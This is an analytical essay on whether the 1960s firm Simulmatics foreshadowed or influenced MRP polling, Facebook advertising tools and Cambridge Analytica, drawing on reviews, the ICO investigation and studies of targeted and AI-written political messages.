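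Rosen finds the thesis an "overreach" for another reason. She argues that people have always dreamed of sorting and analysing others, and that Simulmatics was one attempt among many. She thinks the nineteenth-century projects to classify criminals mattered far more, as did the attempts to predict behaviour from race at the height of the eugenics movement. Governments backed those efforts, which also had, unlike Simulmatics, a large and enthusiastic public.

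Kazemi, who calls himself an amateur computer historian, had spent a long time researching the period and had never heard of the company. It doesn't appear anywhere in his extensive notes on ARPA's records from the late 1960s and early 1970s. He admits that the firm was in decline by then, and its Saigon work was over by 1968 at the latest, so its absence is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, the absence is consistent with Simulmatics having been a very small part of ARPA's business, even though ARPA provided most of Simulmatics' own.

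Kazemi thinks a book about RAND or the System Development Corporation, which grew out of RAND and wrote software for US air defences, would suit the thesis much better. Both were large organisations that outlived Simulmatics, so a historian looking for influence would have far more to examine. But a book about them would have been less surprising, because RAND is still well known.

Kramer grants that Simulmatics failed but defends the book as a history of ideas, since a firm that could not predict much can still show what Cold War liberals hoped computers would do for them. The firm's client list supports him. Federal officials would not have hired Simulmatics to forecast riots after its work in Vietnam had gone badly unless they very much wanted what it was selling.

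The firm is therefore good evidence about its backers, but their aims did not originate with it. Kramer himself notes that after the Second World War, the Defense Department, the Ford Foundation and RAND began asking social scientists to study the future, years before Greenfield founded the company. Simulmatics may even have set those aims back. By the 1970s, Lepore writes, the automated simulation of human behaviour "had fallen into disrepute", and ARPA thought the firm had contributed to this.

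## Does a line run from Simulmatics to Facebook and Cambridge Analytica?

A failed firm can still influence later ones if its people, methods or writings reach them. Lepore makes both a weaker and a stronger claim about Simulmatics. In a New Yorker article that History News Network excerpts, she writes that its founders "thought of it all" decades before Facebook and Google, which is only a claim that they came first. She also says the firm "incubated" Facebook, Palantir and Google, and a reviewer on Book Marks finds her less convincing there. Kazemi complains that she repeats the comparison without supporting it, as if two things that sound alike must be the same. He has a point about the book, but other writers have suggested connections that a reader can examine.

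### Pool's books and the internet politics of the 1990s

Kramer traces a line from Simulmatics, where Pool did much of his work in the 1960s, to a libertarian manifesto of the 1990s. Pool went on to write *Technologies of Freedom* and *Technologies without Boundaries*. One of his admirers was Stewart Brand, who had edited the Whole Earth Catalog, an influential counterculture publication, and had written ecstatically in Rolling Stone in 1972 about hippie programmers playing the computer game Spacewar. Brand praised Pool in his book *The Media Lab* (1987). In the 1990s Pool's two books became key texts for the manifesto, the Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age. It came from the Progress and Freedom Foundation, a libertarian group with ties to the Republican politician Newt Gingrich.

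This chain is better evidence than a resemblance because it consists of named people reading named books. But in *Technologies of Freedom* (1983), Pool argued that electronic communication deserved the same protection from government control as print, and a libertarian think tank could adopt that argument without caring about voter types or simulation. The chain would prove descent only if Brand and his readers had also taken from Pool an interest in predicting behaviour, and Kramer doesn't show that.

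The chain does help Lepore connect the firm's Cold War liberals to Silicon Valley's libertarians. Pool, who took the Pentagon's money in the 1960s, gave opponents of regulation an argument in the 1980s. Since Lepore's main complaint is that nobody made rules for the data business, Pool's later books may matter more to her case than the People Machine does.

Kramer contrasts all this with Fred Turner's account of Silicon Valley's origins. But both accounts run through Brand. If Brand read Pool with enthusiasm in the 1980s, that adds an influence to Turner's account without diminishing the role of the hippies.

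### The method that pollsters use now

The best evidence that a Simulmatics technique survived is a 2019 manual for political scientists, *Estimating State Public Opinion With Multi-Level Regression and Poststratification using R*. In it, Kastellec, Lax and Phillips teach a method usually shortened to MRP, which estimates opinion in small areas from national surveys. They write that MRP "has a long history" and give one example, Pool, Abelson and Popkin's book about the 1960 simulation.

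The problem MRP solves is that a national poll of 1,400 people contains hardly anybody from Wyoming. In the manual's example, which concerns support for same-sex marriage in 2004, the researchers divide adults into six groups by race and sex, four by age and four by education. That makes 96 kinds of person, and with 50 states and Washington, D.C., it makes 4,896 cells. A regression first estimates the share of supporters in every cell. The researchers then average the cells within each state, giving each cell a weight equal to the number of such people in the census:

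state estimate = sum of (people in cell × estimated support in cell) ÷ sum of people in cells

The averaging step, poststratification, is essentially what Simulmatics did when it combined its 480 voter types according to their share of each state's electorate. The methods differ in the regression step. The manual's five polls have 6,341 respondents in total, or about 1.3 per cell, so a raw percentage for each cell would be worthless. Simulmatics avoided this problem by using years of old polls, but Kastellec and colleagues warn that pooling many years of surveys can hide changes in opinion. MRP needs far fewer respondents because it also uses data from other groups to estimate each group's opinion.

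The smaller a group is, the more its estimate relies on data from other groups. In the simplest version, a group's estimate combines its own average, weighted by n ÷ (n + k), with the overall average. The number of respondents in the group is n, and k is large when groups differ little. If k is 20 and overall support is 40 per cent, a group of five people with 80 per cent support gets a weight of 0.2 and an estimate of 48 per cent. A group of 500 with the same support gets a weight of about 0.96 and an estimate of 78 per cent. MRP makes this adjustment for age, education, race and state at once.

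MRP also allows similar people to differ from state to state, which the People Machine did not. But Simulmatics sorted people by religion and party, and sorting by religion was useful in an election about a Catholic candidate. The American census records neither, so the manual has to leave both out of its cells. It brings religion back in as the share of evangelical Protestants and Mormons in each state.

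A citation in a manual shows that later scholars recognise a forerunner, but not that the inventors of MRP worked from it. In *MRP (multilevel regression and poststratification; Mister P)* (2019), a blog post, the statistician Andrew Gelman dates the first MRP paper to 1997 and says that he and his co-author were combining two existing ideas from survey sampling, regression estimation and small-area estimation. He would accept a date in the 1970s for those components. Pool's approach did have academic followers after the firm went bankrupt. In 1972, the political scientist Ronald Weber and colleagues used a computer to simulate state electorates from demographic voter types. That makes a modest line of descent plausible. Political scientists were also still citing Simulmatics' best work half a century later, which counts against Lepore's remark that the firm "completely vanished".

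Phil Swatton, a political methodologist and data scientist, concedes in *Some Complaints About Lepore's If Then, Which I Otherwise Enjoyed* (2026) that the firm was "an ancestor of the quantitative political science of today". But he also explains why this line of research leads away from Cambridge Analytica. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) can be wrong about many individuals and still get a state right, as long as the errors cancel out. They don't cancel out for a company that chooses an advertisement for each voter, because every wrong guess sends somebody the wrong advertisement.

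### Mailing lists

Campaigns did come to use computers to reach individuals, and McKelvey tells much of that story in *SimPolitics*, which runs from the 1960s to the late 1980s. He began it after finding a 1972 book, *Computers and Political Campaigning*, and realising that people had been promising a computer revolution in campaigns for at least 40 years. Simulmatics is one of the cases in that book. McKelvey told Rorotoko that the firm "only gets a footnote" before "the book" moves on to databases and direct mail. He seems to mean the 1972 book, though he could mean his own. He calls Lepore's history "fantastic".

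A 1972 guide to campaign computing contains so little about Simulmatics that it suggests people in the trade had already lost interest two years after the bankruptcy. They had a practical reason to prefer databases. Direct mail requires a name, an address and some reason to think the person will vote or give money. The People Machine could estimate how a type of voter would react to a speech, but it couldn't supply addresses.

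Cambridge Analytica's files belong to the mailing-list tradition. After the scandal, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020) reviewed 31 servers, 42 computers and more than 300,000 documents from the firm and others connected with it, and reported to Parliament. As of September 2015, the company's data included voter files with about 50 facts each on 160 million Americans, and consumer data from the brokers Acxiom and Infogroup with about 500 facts each on the same number of people. It also had Facebook "likes" for 30 million people. Staff matched the Facebook data to the older files by name, date of birth and location.

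The methods were just as ordinary. The ICO found that most of the analysis used free, widely used software libraries, and found no sign of proprietary technology. The personality scores came from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic who had already worked on inferring personality from Facebook likes. The investigators were not looking for origins in the 1960s, so they might have missed an old influence. But voter lists, data brokers, a personality quiz and free software account for nearly everything they found, and none of these has to be traced back to Simulmatics.

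Facebook's own advertising tools resemble Simulmatics' voter types more closely. AggregateIQ, a Canadian contractor that worked with Cambridge Analytica's parent company and for the Vote Leave campaign in Britain, used these tools to select people by age, sex, location and interests. It also used "lookalike audiences", in which an advertiser uploads a list of people and Facebook finds others like them. Both systems treat a person as a member of a group of similar people. However, Simulmatics defined its 480 groups in advance from poll responses, while Facebook can build a new group for each advertiser from what its users do. The resemblance is good evidence that Simulmatics was a precursor, but not that Facebook's tools descend from its work.

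Two groups can also arrive at the same idea because they have the same new machine. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025) places Pool's election simulation in a history that ends with experiments on AI language models. Holme and Tsvetkova compare the simulation's role in the 1960s to that of election predictors and prediction markets today. They mainly argue that social scientists take up each new technology quickly and that the resulting lines of work develop side by side, which makes the history hard to arrange as a timeline. On this account, somebody was going to simulate voters soon after computers reached universities. Holme and Tsvetkova do connect today's degrowth movement to *Limits to Growth*, the early 1970s report based on the engineer Jay Forrester's computer models, but they draw no such line from Pool to Facebook.

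### Objections to the Cambridge Analytica label

Lepore describes the firm as "Cold War America's Cambridge Analytica", a phrase one reviewer on Book Marks called "gaudy hucksterism". The reviewer thought the indictment felt hyperbolic after such a catalogue of the firm's failures, and added that prediction machines are useful for, among other things, finding a commercial audience for Harvard historians.

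Swatton's more technical objection is to Lepore's paraphrase of Simulmatics' founding statement. The company said it would engage "in estimating probable human behaviour by the use of computer technology", which Lepore describes as a proposal to predict the future. Swatton replies that in statistics, to predict is to estimate an unknown quantity, which can lie in the present. Estimating the share of Ohio voters who favour some policy today is a prediction in this sense, whereas a forecast concerns what has not happened yet. Doubting that machines can forecast human affairs is therefore not an objection to most of what quantitative social scientists do.

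Swatton's distinction between estimating and forecasting is sound, and Lepore does move from one sense to the other. But it is a better defense of his own profession than of Simulmatics, because the firm did both. Its first report for the Democrats was an estimate, showing that eight states with high Black turnout held 210 of the 537 electoral votes. Swatton calls this "rather rudimentary descriptive statistics". The firm was forecasting when it told Robert Kennedy what would follow if his brother confronted the religious issue. It also made a forecast in Rochester, where, Swatton notes, the team predicted the time of a riot without using a computer.

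He thinks the firm was at most "a rather incompetent precursor" of polling companies such as YouGov, and his main reason is consent. People who answer a pollster know they are doing so, can refuse, and often get paid. Going by the figures in the ICO report, only about one in 290 of the people whose data Kogan collected had used his Facebook quiz. The rest were friends of those users and had merely failed to change a privacy setting.

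This difference is decisive for the election work. Simulmatics reused answers that people had willingly given to Gallup and Roper, and although none of them had agreed to help a political consultancy, the firm needed only their voter types. But Swatton himself describes the firm's researchers in Vietnam arriving in military jeeps, which probably led villagers to take them for the CIA. A farmer questioned in those circumstances has about as much choice as a Facebook user whose data is collected because a friend took a quiz. Lepore would therefore have a stronger case for likening how the two companies treated people if she based it on the Vietnam work rather than the Kennedy campaign.

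Swatton also finds a tension in the view that predicting behaviour is both impossible and wicked. "It is difficult to do evil with a tool that doesn't work," he writes. This is a fair reply to people who feared that the People Machine would take over elections, but his own examples show that it fails as a general rule. Police went into a neighbourhood because of the Rochester forecast, whether or not it had any merit. The ICO fined Facebook £500,000 over its handling of people's data without having to show that an advertisement changed anybody's vote. Swatton sees "a lot wrong" with using data for profit without consent, and presumably accepts that this wrong doesn't depend on results.

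### Why people believed both companies

Geoff Shullenberger, in The New Atlantis, agrees that Simulmatics and Cambridge Analytica were alike, and finds the likeness in their publicity. He writes that the uproar over the Harper's article anticipated the panic about Cambridge Analytica "in nearly every detail". Each company boasted about its powers and journalists believed the boasts, so the resulting alarm served as advertising. Even the UNIVAC that inspired Greenfield on election night in 1952 was partly for show, since the machine in the CBS studio was a fake and the working computer did the calculations in Philadelphia.

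The British investigation largely supports him. Cambridge Analytica advertised "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans", which the ICO thought may have been an exaggeration. The national data sets in the ICO's partial inventory add up to roughly 4,100 data points for the people the company knew most about. Its models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but their accuracy on anyone else was "likely much lower". Some employees doubted the methods and worried about what their leaders were telling the public. Simulmatics had at least compared its 1960 simulation with an election result that hadn't been used to build it, and published the comparison.

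The investigators also contradicted a common belief about Brexit that Lepore shares. The ICO found that the company did limited work for the Leave.EU group on membership data from UKIP, an anti-EU party, and nothing beyond early enquiries in the referendum campaign itself. The data Kogan gave the company couldn't have been used there because it concerned American voters. Four years later, *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) still described the company as having used Facebook data to target advertisements in the referendum.

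Shullenberger slightly overstates the evidence when he says there is good reason to think the company had no effect on the 2016 election. The ICO did not measure any effect on votes. It found that the company had used its scores to identify clusters of voters for possible advertising, and it suspected that some of Kogan's data was used in the 2016 campaign, but it could not determine which data was used in which part. A small effect therefore remains possible, though the claim of a large one is unsupported.

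Shullenberger then asks why people kept trying to simulate human behaviour after it failed so badly in the 1960s, a question he thinks Lepore leaves open. She offers a partial answer by blaming slow computers, weak models and the staff. As she tells it, the scientists had little business sense and the president drank too much. Faults like these gave later firms reason to hope they would do better, but Shullenberger suspects that they mostly didn't. He turns to the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard, who argued that models come to replace the reality they represent. An analyst of the Vietnam war models described something like this when he said the team could read its results to the second decimal place but "had no idea whether it was true".

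A plainer explanation is that a campaign can't rerun an election without the consultant to see whether the consultant made a difference. The consultant can claim credit for a win and blame a loss on a weak candidate, so a seller can survive for a long time with a product that does nothing. Sellers also benefit because some election forecasting works. Shullenberger concedes that the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight has a solid enough record, and a buyer who knows that statisticians can estimate a state's vote may well believe that they can also change it.

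### Whether targeted messages work

Researchers have since tested the part of Cambridge Analytica's pitch that its investigators could not, with conflicting results. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) describes an experiment in which Matz and colleagues showed people advertisements matched to their personality, reaching them indirectly through other traits associated with it, much as Cambridge Analytica did. Users clicked more often on the matched advertisements. In another experiment, Tappin and colleagues found that targeted political messages did up to 70 per cent better than the best single message sent to everyone. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites further studies in which advertisements matched to personality were more persuasive. *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025) cites a study by Endres in which messages on selected issues raised support for the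 sender and lowered it for the opponent.

Against these, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment in which Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages using up to nine facts about each recipient. On average, the tailored messages were no more persuasive than a good generic one. Another experiment in the same survey found that matching product advertisements to a person's openness helped, but matching them to neuroticism didn't. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* identifies three studies that measured how targeting AI-written messages affected people's attitudes, and none found a significant difference.

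Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. A click takes little effort and may reflect only curiosity. The figure of 70 per cent is also relative. If the best general message changes the minds of two people in a hundred, a targeted one that does 70 per cent better changes about three and a half. That could decide a very close election, but it is far less than the mind control that newspapers wrote about in 2018. In many experiments, the researchers also know their subjects' traits because they asked. Cambridge Analytica had to guess the personality of most of the voters in its files, and a message matched to the wrong personality loses the benefit of targeting. The studies suggest that targeting sometimes helps a little, but they give no reason to think that the company's profiles were good enough to benefit.

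*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* suggests that dialogue may change political views more effectively than fixed messages. An AI chatbot can answer whatever objection a person raises without purchased data about them, so its success would be little evidence about whether profiling voters works.
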